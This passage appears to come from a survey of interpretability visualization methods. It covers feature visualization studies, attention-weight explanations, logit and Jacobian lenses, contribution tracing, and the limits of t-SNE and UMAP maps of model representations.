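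Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and almost the same with photographs. People who saw no reference images got 60%, presumably by using common sense about which parts of a photograph matter. A simple rule, always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible, scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did at most six percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. However, the patches had a fixed size and shape and couldn't cover an eye without covering some of the face, so a test with more precise patches might have shown a difference.

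| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more activating photograph, 18 references (Borowski and colleagues) | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| The same, one reference | About 65% | 73% | Not tested |
| Choose the less damaging patch, nine references (Zimmermann and colleagues) | About 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

These results all came from one older network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the easier task with nine networks, collecting over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. Larger networks did not have clearer units, even though they have more room to give each pattern a unit of its own. People's accuracy with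 photographs was around 80% for every network, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for Inception-V1. For every network, people again did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

Even the 80% accuracy overstates how well the method works. People could tell the photographs that activated a unit most from those that activated it least, but their accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose test photographs with less extreme activations.

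Studies on this scale are expensive, and the responses were published partly to help others develop automatic measures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes several. Its method converts a unit's example images into numerical representations of their meaning, then computes how clear their common theme is and whether they contain several distinct themes. User studies compared the scores with human judgement. Such a score could identify the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars without anyone having to inspect its images. But a unit whose top images share a clear theme may still respond to other things.

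A review of research on model internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), keeps people in the measurement. It defines the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

By this measure, synthetic images score roughly 0.3 on the task of choosing between extreme photographs but only 0.07 on the patch task, so their usefulness depends heavily on what someone wants to predict.

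### Does the network treat synthetic images like photographs?

A synthetic image could also mislead because the network processes it in an unusual way. To check for this, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, generated images for units in the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known class. They then ran the images through the network and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those that photographs produce.

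The comparison uses rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the units of a layer in a similar order. Two photographs of the same class set the upper reference point, and two photographs of different classes set the lower one. The result for a layer is

(s_synthetic − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

where s_synthetic is the similarity between a synthetic image and photographs of its own class. A value of 1 means that the synthetic cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other. A value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza would.

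The values were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The synthetic cat therefore activates the cat unit mostly by a different route than images of real cats do. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

Some difference in the earliest layers is expected, since synthetic images have strange colours and textures. The low similarity in the middle layers is more damaging, because Olah and colleagues had described some of these layers as responding to parts of objects. However, photographs of a class often share a background as well as an object, such as blue sky behind aeroplanes, so a synthetic image without the sky would be less similar to them even if it showed exactly what the unit detects. The check also covered only the output units of one network. It is good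 evidence of a problem with this method, but doesn't show how bad the problem is for units in the middle of a network, which are the ones people most need pictures of.

Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on ordinary photographs hardly changes.

### What the maximum leaves out

Better optimization would not solve every problem with feature visualization. A visualization shows the input that activates a unit most, and sometimes also the one that activates it least. Geirhos and colleagues proved that we can infer very little from these two inputs about how the unit responds to others.

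For example, suppose x measures how strongly striped an image is, from 0 to 1. One unit's activation is x¹⁰, and another's is 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰.

| Stripes, x | x¹⁰ | 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.75 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units respond least to images with no stripes and most to images with perfect stripes, so their feature visualizations would be identical. Yet the x¹⁰ unit barely responds until the stripes are nearly perfect, while the other responds almost fully to faint stripes. A person who had seen only the visualizations could do no better than guess a response of 0.5 to a half-striped image, and would be wrong by about 0.5 for either unit.

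The theorem generalizes this. Guessing the midpoint between the minimum and maximum is never wrong by more than half the range, and for neural networks in general, no other way of using the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error. Knowing the extremes also can't guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if we know that the function always rises, as it does in both examples. The main exceptions are constant functions and straight lines with a single input, where two points determine everything in between, but nothing in an image network is that simple.

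The theorem rules out a guarantee because a misleading unit could exist, but it doesn't show that most units are misleading. The participants who scored 82% clearly learned something from the synthetic images. Still, the theorem fits the drop in accuracy on less extreme photographs, since the pictures omit the middle of the range.

Photographs have the same limitation if a tool displays only the few that activate a unit most. But a dataset contains images from the whole range of activation, as Olah and colleagues pointed out, so a tool could also show some that activate the unit at 25%, 50% and 75% of its maximum. CNNVis shows only the top five patches and Summit only the top ten.

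### Using the pictures to form hypotheses

Olah and colleagues, who support feature visualization, wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and treated it as one tool to combine with others. In their dog-fur example, one picture suggested a hypothesis, more pictures changed it, and photographs from the dataset supported the new version. With photographs alone, they might have found it harder to separate fur from dogs, although the spoon would have been a strong clue.

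Geirhos and colleagues, who are critical of these pictures, consider them useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advise combining them with dataset examples. Other tools can add context. A saliency map marks the parts of one photograph that influenced an output, and Activation Atlas arranges pictures of many averaged activations on a single map.

There is little evidence that seeing photographs and synthetic images together makes people better at predicting activations. In the patch experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, a group that saw five photographs and four synthetic images was about as accurate as the groups that saw only one kind. Comparing the two kinds may still help a careful researcher reject a bad hypothesis, but these experiments didn't measure that skill, which is different from choosing between two patches in a few seconds.

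## Hidden states and attention in language models

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks. These read a text one word at a time and keep a hidden state, a list of activations that they update at every step:

hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the list of numbers that represents the current word, and hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state. All the information the network keeps about earlier words passes through the hidden state, so researchers who wanted to know what a recurrent network had learned started by studying it.

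### Searching for phrases with the same pattern

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) draws each hidden unit as a line running along the text, higher where the unit is more active. Several hundred lines are hard to read together, so the user filters them by selecting a phrase, such as "a little prince", and setting a threshold. The tool keeps only the units that stay at or above the threshold for every word of the phrase. The user can also require those units to be below the threshold on the words just before and after the phrase.

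The tool then searches a large dataset for other passages where the same units are active. It ranks passages by the number of active units they share with the selection, breaks ties in favour of those with fewer extra active units, and lists the top 50. Coloured labels can show each word's part of speech.

Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a network trained to predict the next word of newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", all the matches were noun phrases, though they began with different words. Selecting "has invited" brought up verb phrases. A few searches couldn't establish a general pattern, so they worked outside the tool to compute the on/off pattern for every labelled phrase in a standard dataset. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into separate groups. That is good evidence that the hidden states differ between the two, although the network may not use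 the difference when it predicts a word.

Single units were much less informative. In text, the team found few units with a clear meaning, other than those that corresponded to quotation marks, brackets and commas. The tool became hard to use with more than about 500 units, and overviews of the whole hidden state revealed little.

### A missing word in a translation

*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a second tool from much the same team, lets the user follow a translation through the model to find where it went wrong. In its main example, the model translated a German sentence about journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets, but it dropped "dunkel", the word for "dark", and wrote "when it gets to the streets". The user checks five stages in turn to find the error.

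| Stage | What the user finds |
|---|---|
| Encoder: turns the German words into hidden states | The training examples with the most similar states mostly contain forms of "dunkel" |
| Decoder: represents the English text so far | Similar states in the training data lead on to "dark", "darker" or "darkness" |
| Attention: links English positions to German words | A thick line joins the right position to "dunkel" |
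| Prediction: gives each possible next word a probability | "To" is slightly more likely than "dark" |
| Search: keeps a few of the likeliest partial translations | None of them contains "dark" |

The user concludes that the search kept too few candidates. Clicking on "dark" forces the model to use that word, and the rest of the translation then comes out correctly. This last step is the strongest evidence because it tests the effect of a change. But it doesn't show whether the error came from the search or from the prediction stage, which had scored the wrong word slightly higher.

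The user ruled out an error in the attention stage based only on a thick line. This relies on the line showing which word the model was using, an assumption researchers soon began to debate.

### From queries and keys to weights

A transformer has no recurrent state. Information moves between tokens only through attention. Each attention head multiplies a token's list in the residual stream by three weight matrices to get three shorter lists, called the query q, the key k and the value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

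αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and d is the number of entries. The rest is softmax, so each token's weights add up to 1. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

This example uses the text "The cat slept", with d = 4 and made-up numbers. The query for "slept" is (2, 1, 0, 1), and its weights are calculated as follows.

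| Token | Key | q · k | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (2, 0, 1, 2) | 6 | 3 | 0.84 |
| cat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| slept | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The other two tokens have their own queries, so the head produces a 3 by 3 matrix of weights. In GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every weight on a later token is zero. In BERT, a token can also attend to later tokens.

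### Lines and matrices

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, which shows attention weights at three scales. The head view prints the text in two columns and connects each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with thicker lines for larger weights. The model view shrinks every head to a thumbnail and arranges the thumbnails in a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head, which gives 384 thumbnails for BERT-Large. Only the overall shape is visible at this size, but the criss-cross pattern of heads that link two sentences is still recognizable. The neuron view shows the individual entries of the queries and keys.

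Some heads have simple patterns, such as each word attending to the one before it. In one GPT-2 head, the weights fell steadily with distance. The neuron view showed that the head's queries were nearly the same for every word, and that a few entries accounted for most of the decline. This explanation is sound because the weights are computed directly from those entries.

In a more speculative example, Vig gave GPT-2 small the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" or "He". The continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" the doctor, and Vig found a head where "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor". Vig suggests that this head is a possible source of gender bias. But the visualization shows only that the head's weights are consistent with that bias, and other heads could have produced the same continuations without this one.

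In *exBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) warned against relying on attention alone. Their tool draws curves between tokens, alongside a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head. It also has a search like the one in LSTMVis. When the user picks a token, the tool finds the 50 words in a reference text with the most similar internal representations.

In their example, they hid the word "escape" in a sentence about a girl who runs to a pub to escape the din of her city. In an early layer, the representation of the hidden word most resembled punctuation and words like "the". A few layers later it resembled verbs, and BERT's final guesses included "see" and "hear". They also searched by the combined output of all the heads in one layer. In 18 of the 50 matches, the strongest attention went to the verb's direct object, yet no single head in that layer specialized in direct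 objects, so someone browsing heads one at a time would have missed this pattern. The exact counts don't mean much because the reference text was a single book, *The Wizard of Oz*.

Other tools display the queries and keys rather than the weights, as *AttentionViz* (2023) does by plotting both on one map.

### Do the weights explain a prediction?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the assumption behind many attention visualizations, that words with high weights are responsible for the output. They mostly used recurrent networks with a single attention layer just before the output, trained on tasks such as classifying film reviews.

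They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when the word is left out. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leaving words out. For newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was around 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, agreement with the gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. One likely reason is that a recurrent network's state at a given word also contains information about the words around it, so a weight on that position applies to those words too.

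Jain and Wallace then held the trained model fixed and substituted different attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found a very different set that highlighted "was" and gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. They argued that if two contradictory heatmaps fit the same prediction, neither can be trusted as the explanation.

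Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's first experiment but not their second, which swapped in attention weights that no trained model had produced. A model computes its attention weights with parts that are trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had also searched for substitute weights separately for each review. An average review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result.

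Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore ran several tests. They forced all the attention weights to be equal and found that accuracy on two news datasets hardly fell, so those datasets couldn't show whether attention explains anything. For the remaining datasets, they trained new models to match the original's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. This worked, but when the weights differed from the originals as much as in Jain and Wallace's search, the predictions changed more than in that search.

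They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of a perfect 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights evidently contained useful information about which words matter. The adversarial weights also did much worse than the original ones on two of the other three datasets, but just as well on one about anaemia.

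They concluded that the answer depends on what someone wants from an explanation. Attention can give a plausible account of a prediction, but the adversarial models are a reason not to treat it as the only faithful account.

Later papers questioned the adversarial tests. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argued that a model trained to copy another's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to rely on similar patterns in the data, and that very different weights might be a second legitimate explanation rather than a misleading one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the trained adversaries to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but couldn't get them to work. So alternative weights seem to be easy to find partly because the classification tasks are simple. These findings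 still don't establish that a heatmap of weights shows why a model gave its answer.

### What a weight leaves out

Even without these experiments, the formula is a reason for caution, because a weight determines how much of a value gets passed on, but the picture doesn't show the value. Suppose the three tokens in the worked example have these values, shortened to two entries each.

| Token | Weight | Value | Length of value | Weight × length |
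|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.84 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| cat | 0.11 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.57 |
| slept | 0.04 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.04 |

BertViz would draw a thick line to "The" and a faint one to "cat", but "cat" adds almost seven times as much to the output. Real attention heads may also give a large weight to a token that adds little. Vig notes that GPT-2's heavy attention to the first token is probably a kind of null attention, with no particular meaning. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a viewer that ranks the sources of an attention update by the product in the last column instead of by the weight.

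The product is still only a size and doesn't show what the value contains, which after several layers may have little to do with the word printed at that position. For example, Zahedi and colleagues prompted Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers, to answer "Russia" with its capital, then replaced the state at "Russia" with the corresponding state from a prompt about Japan. Replacing the state at layers up to 21 changed the answer from Moscow to Tokyo. From layer 22 on, the replacement had no effect because later tokens had already picked up the information needed for the answer. A thick line to "Russia" in layer 25 would therefore not show where the answer came from.

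### Reading intermediate states as words

One way to see what a state contains is to translate it into words. At the end of a run, the model rescales the last state and multiplies it by its output matrix W_U to get the logits. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the state hₗ after any layer l:

zₗ = W_U norm(hₗ)

Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that this gives the tokens the model would rank highest if the later layers added nothing. A tool can do this for every token at every layer and show the top prediction in each cell of a grid.

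In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried the method with 13 philosophy graduate students. One of them wrote a prompt of paired words, "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:", and saw "steward" ranked highly in the middle layers before the model produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The final output doesn't show that "steward" had ranked highly. The student was understandably unsure whether they could infer anything about the model in general from this example.

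The logit lens assumes that intermediate states are already in a format the output matrix can decode, but in early layers they often aren't. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top tokens in those layers came mostly from outside the 1,000 most common. This is probably because the readings were much like random picks from a vocabulary that contains far more rare tokens than common ones.

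Two newer methods convert the hidden state before reading it. The tuned lens learns a separate conversion for each layer, Aₗhₗ + bₗ, by training it to reproduce the model's final prediction. Common words dominate its predictions from the early layers. The 2025 paper checked whether the lens itself favoured common words by retraining it with those words weighted differently, and the results held up. This rules out that bias as the explanation, but a lens trained to anticipate the final prediction can succeed without showing how the model reaches it.

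The Jacobian lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix Jₗ, which describes how a small change at layer l affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* lets anyone try it online. Zahedi and colleagues found that it reads answers a layer or two earlier than the logit lens. Because Jₗ is an average, the lens works less well for words whose behavior varies. It recognized a country's name at the name's own position almost from the first layer, but for ordinary words in antonym and translation prompts, the right word ranked only about 200th at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses did worse.

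### Readable is not the same as used

A more basic limitation of all three lenses is that they decode a word without testing whether it plays any part in the computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the logit lens correlational for this reason. One can test for such a role by changing the state and rerunning the rest of the model.

Zahedi and colleagues did this with two-step questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The Jacobian lens showed "Texas" at two places in the grid, at the word "Dallas" and at the end of the prompt, just before "Austin". At "Dallas", they replaced the part of the hidden state that the lens decodes as "Texas" with the equivalent for "California". The model's answer changed from Austin, at a probability of 92%, to Sacramento, at 89%. Over many such questions, swaps at the city's name could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. The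 intermediate answer was just as readable at the end of the prompt, but the model did not use it there. Someone reading only the grid would probably have guessed the opposite, since the final answer appears at the end of the prompt.

A lens can also miss information that matters. In the antonym and translation prompts, swapping words with the Jacobian lens almost never worked, but copying in the whole state from another prompt worked 80–88% of the time, so the state contained information that the lens didn't capture. These experiments covered one small model and only questions it answered correctly, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a word the lens reads from a state may have no effect on the model's answer.

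Lincroft and colleagues built the same kind of test into a tool for beginners, who drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's and see whether the answer changes. In a trial with 61 non-experts, the researchers couldn't detect a difference in quiz scores between people using this tool and those using Transformer Explainer. The new tool did encourage people to experiment, as 21 of its 32 users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 using Transformer Explainer.

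### Tracing contributions backwards

Rerunning the model for every cell is slow. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool from Meta that estimates from a single run which parts of the model contributed to a prediction. It draws a graph with a column for each token, a node for the token's state after each block, and lines for the attention and feed-forward steps that connect them. The graph shows only connections above an importance threshold, which the user sets with a slider. Clicking a line shows the attention head most responsible for it, with maps of the head's weights and contributions side by side. Clicking a node applies the logit lens to that state and lists the words that the latest update promoted or suppressed.

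The method comes from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*. Every state y is a sum of vectors, one from each incoming connection. The proximity of a vector z to the sum is

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A connection's importance is its share of the total proximity. The algorithm starts at the final state, keeps the connections above the threshold, moves down to the states they come from, and repeats.

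For example, the vectors (3, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1) add up to y = (3, 2), with ‖y‖ = 5. Their distances from y are 1, 4 and 5, which gives proximities of 4, 1 and 0 and importances of 80%, 20% and zero. Yet the sum would have been (4, 1) without the third vector. The measure can therefore give little or no importance to a component that cancels part of what the others add.

The method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it traces what a head passed on but not why the head attended to that token. The lists of promoted words can also miss a head's contribution. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a head will score low, even with a tuned lens, if its output points towards the answer only after a later feed-forward block has transformed it.

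Tracing is faster than patching, which replaces activations one at a time. Ferrando and Voita traced a batch of 50 examples in 5 seconds, while an automated version of patching took 8 minutes. Each test sentence introduced two people, such as Mary and John, then repeated one of the names, as in "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small should complete this with the other name, "Mary". The traced graphs consisted largely of attention heads that earlier patching experiments had identified, plus several that were active regardless of the task.

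Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested the method's scores for input tokens on 300 sentences. They blanked out the tokens one by one, starting with either the most or the least important. If the scores are accurate, the model's prediction should collapse sooner when the most important tokens are removed first. It did for 99% of the sentences, compared with 49% when they ranked tokens at random. This is strong evidence that the scores identify which tokens matter.

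These scores are less useful for explaining why the model chose one answer over another, because they can't be negative and don't depend on the answer. Chen and colleagues used prompts with three different names to measure how much one name contributed to predicting itself and to predicting another name. The method gave 7.2% in both cases, so it can't separate evidence for "Mary" from evidence for "John". Methods that trace a particular answer, including the newer graphs built from features, are designed to make this distinction.

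Chen and colleagues' tracing method distinguishes between answers, but it has trouble with components that contribute to everything. Parts of the first layer received high scores on every prompt, even when no name was repeated and the task didn't arise. To filter them out, the researchers had to compare each prompt with a matched one that lacked the task. Ferrando and Voita removed their all-purpose heads in the same way, although they had given up patching partly to avoid hand-made comparison prompts.

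## Two-dimensional maps of a model's representations

A projection shows thousands of items at once in a scatterplot, whereas most of the internal views described so far show one text or unit at a time. Each point stands for one item, such as a sentence, and items that the model represents similarly should appear close together, as in the map of film reviews in Google's Language Interpretability Tool. However, no flat map can show every distance correctly, and people often draw conclusions from distances that the common methods aren't designed to preserve.

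### From vectors to points

A program collects a vector, or list of numbers, for every item. For a film review, this could be the residual stream at the last token in one layer. For a unit, it could be the unit's activations on a fixed set of inputs. The program then measures the distances between the vectors and arranges points in the plane to match them.

The simplest method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the two directions in which the vectors vary most and plots each item's position along them. Two groups that differ only in a third direction overlap on the map. But the same data always gives the same map, and no two points appear further apart than they really are.

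A more popular method, t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), concentrates on near neighbours. It converts the distance Dᵢⱼ between items i and j into a probability that is high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant items:

p(j|i) = exp(−Dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−Dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum covers every item k other than i, and σᵢ sets how far item i's neighbourhood extends. Averaging p(j|i) with p(i|j) and dividing by the number of items gives one value per pair, pᵢⱼ. The program then scatters the points at random near the centre of the plane and computes a matching value from each distance dᵢⱼ on the map:

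qᵢⱼ = (1 + dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + dₖₗ²)⁻¹

The loss measures the mismatch between the two sets of values:

C = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The program moves every point slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this about 1,000 times. Each move pulls together pairs that are too far apart on the map and pushes apart pairs that are too close.

The two kinds of error affect the loss very differently. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.01, the map has separated two neighbours, and the pair adds 0.23 to the loss. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.1, the map has put two unrelated items together, and the pair's own term is −0.02. This second error raises the loss only because it lowers q for the other pairs.

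UMAP, the main alternative, starts by linking each item to its k nearest neighbours. According to *UMAP* (2018), the link from i to j has the weight

w = exp(−max(0, Dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The program picks σᵢ so that the weights of an item's links add up to log₂ k. It then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes them away from randomly chosen other points.

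The main setting in both methods is the size of the neighbourhood. In t-SNE this is the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours considered for each item, which is typically between 5 and 50. In UMAP it is the number of neighbours, k. A small k shows fine detail but can break the data into fragments, while a large k favours the broad shape. UMAP also has a minimum distance setting, which controls how tightly points can pack together. Its developers call this setting "essentially aesthetic".

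Both methods use randomness, so the layout can change from run to run. They can also show patterns that are only noise. UMAP's developers picked points at random from inside a cube, and at low values of k the map showed structure that the cube didn't have. They compare this to seeing constellations among the stars.

### Four points that don't fit

Suppose a model represents "cat", "horse", "piano" and "river" by four vectors that are all exactly 1 unit apart. In three dimensions, they can form the corners of a triangular pyramid. In two dimensions, three of them can form an equilateral triangle, but the only point equally far from all three corners is the centre, which is 0.58 units from each.

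A square does better, with four sides of length 1 and two diagonals of length 1.41. No layout has a smaller ratio between the longest and shortest distances. Any four points in the plane include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite that angle is at least 1.41 times as long as the shorter of the other two.

The four words could be arranged around the square in three different ways, all equally accurate. One run might put "cat" next to "horse" and diagonally opposite "piano", while another might put "cat" opposite "horse". A viewer who saw only the first map might conclude, without good reason, that the model considers cats more like horses than like pianos.

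The problem gets worse with more dimensions. Van der Maaten and Hinton point out that in ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far apart. Gemma-2-2b's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so 2,305 points can be equally far apart in it.

### What a viewer can read from a map

Since some distances must be wrong, t-SNE and UMAP distort the long ones to keep neighbours together. Their maps are therefore most reliable for showing which items are near neighbours, but even this needs checking against the original vectors. In the square, each word has three equally close neighbours but appears closer to two of them, and on a crowded map an unrelated item may end up nearby because there is no better place for it.

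The size of a cluster means very little, because both methods adjust their scale to each item's surroundings. If UMAP links one item to neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another to neighbours at 10, 20, 30 and 40, it gives both sets of links the same weights: 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. A tight cluster and one ten times as spread out can therefore look the same size on the map.

The width of the gap between two clusters is also a poor guide to how different they are. Doubling the radius around a point gives 1,024 times as much room in ten dimensions but only four times as much in the plane. The plane can't fit all the moderately distant items at the right distance, so t-SNE's formula for q lets them sit much further out. This helps to open up clear gaps between clusters.

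Clusters can look much more distinct on a t-SNE map than they are in the data. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved that any t-SNE map with clear clusters could also have come from data in which the clusters are arbitrarily weak. For example, suppose the data has two clusters, with items 1 unit apart within a cluster and 10 units apart across clusters, so the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance makes the distances 100.005 and 100.5, which are almost equal. But the added constant cancels out of the fraction in the formula for p(j|i), so t-SNE computes the same probabilities and can draw the same two clusters. Real vectors would behave like this if each item had a large component that it shared with no other item.

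A t-SNE map can also fail to show clusters that exist in the data, though earlier proofs show that t-SNE preserves clusters that are round and well separated. The new result doesn't establish how often maps of real data are misleading, but it means that a clear cluster on a t-SNE map only suggests a hypothesis about the model.

### Browsing a map

In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) describe a web tool from Google that can draw PCA and t-SNE maps of any set of vectors. They interviewed engineers and researchers at the company, many of whom wanted to inspect the nearest neighbours of a particular item. For example, someone building a music recommender might want to check that the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" and not a song from *Frozen*.

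When the user clicks a point, the tool lists its nearest neighbours in the original space, with their distances, and highlights them on the map. If the neighbours are scattered across the map, the map is distorted around that point. The user can also select a cluster and rerun the projection on those points alone, so that the other points don't affect the layout.

A third kind of map lets the user choose an axis. The user types two search terms, and the tool averages the vectors matching each term and uses the difference between the averages as the axis. Using this method on a set of common email phrases showed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in full stops and phrases ending in exclamation marks. Positions along such an axis have a definite meaning, unlike horizontal and vertical positions on a t-SNE map.

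*Embedding Atlas* (2025) handles more data than earlier tools, displaying millions of points and linking the map to charts of the items' other properties. ConceptViz uses a map to organise a language model's features.

### An atlas of an image network

A map of photographs shows which ones a network represents similarly, but the viewer has to guess what they have in common. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) replaced the photographs with synthetic images made by feature visualization. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through Inception-V1 and recorded one layer's activations at a single random position in each photograph. They arranged the resulting vectors with UMAP, laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated an image for each average. They labeled each cell with the class that its average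 most supports, estimated from gradients.

In a middle layer, one corner of the atlas is full of animal heads. Fur appears below them, followed by legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. The team also made smaller atlases to compare pairs of classes. One image that supported "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The team guessed that the network used the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

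To test this, they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". They tested ten such patches, designed for various pairs of classes, on 1,000 photographs each. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five, and about half the time when the team chose the best corner and size for each photograph. This is good evidence that the atlas can suggest real weaknesses, although the team picked its examples and says that not every comparison led to a working patch.

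The atlas has the usual problems of synthetic images and some of its own. Each image represents an average of vectors that are close on the map but not necessarily in the original space, and perhaps no photograph ever produced that average. If the grid is coarse, averaging can erase an important pattern. Atlases of two layers, or of two slightly different networks, show similar images in unrelated places. The team tried clustering the original vectors instead, which avoids the projection, but found the resulting images harder to interpret.

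### Queries and keys on one map

*AttentionViz* uses projection to make a map of each attention head, with one point for every token's query and another for its key. The map is useful only if a query appears close to the keys it attends to, but attention depends on the dot product of the query and key, which can be large even when the two are far apart.

The tool therefore adjusts the vectors in two ways that leave attention unchanged. It adds the same vector to every key, which changes all of a query's scores by the same amount. In the earlier example, "slept" had scores of 3, 1 and 0 for the three words. Raising them to 5, 3 and 2 gives the same weights after softmax, 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The tool also multiplies all the queries by a constant and divides all the keys by it, which leaves every dot product the same.

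After these adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. These correlations are for the vectors before projection, and t-SNE or UMAP would add further distortion.

The first screen shows all 144 heads of a model as small maps. Several in BERT's third layer are spirals. Colouring one by word position showed that later words were nearer the middle, and lines drawn over individual sentences confirmed that its tokens attended to the next token. In an image transformer, the team found a head where each patch of the picture attended only to itself. Its query and key weight matrices were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94. In both cases the team used the map to decide where to look, and the stronger evidence came from the attention weights or the matrices. One researcher who tried the tool liked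 the spirals but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?"

### How analysts misuse the maps

Specialists have warned about these distortions for years, with limited effect. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that used projections. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The team concluded from earlier tests that both methods suit finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, while PCA is better for judging distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, and how well separated known classes are. Many papers used t-SNE and UMAP for the tasks better suited to PCA, and 44% of all the papers gave no specific reason for their choice of method. The pattern continued in papers published after widely cited guides to the two methods came out.

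Of 12 people interviewed who use projections in their work, eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a picture that was attractive or easy to interpret, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. This is worrying because a person who keeps changing the settings until the clusters separate will often succeed, whatever the data looks like. Three chose UMAP partly because they thought reviewers might object to a less familiar method.

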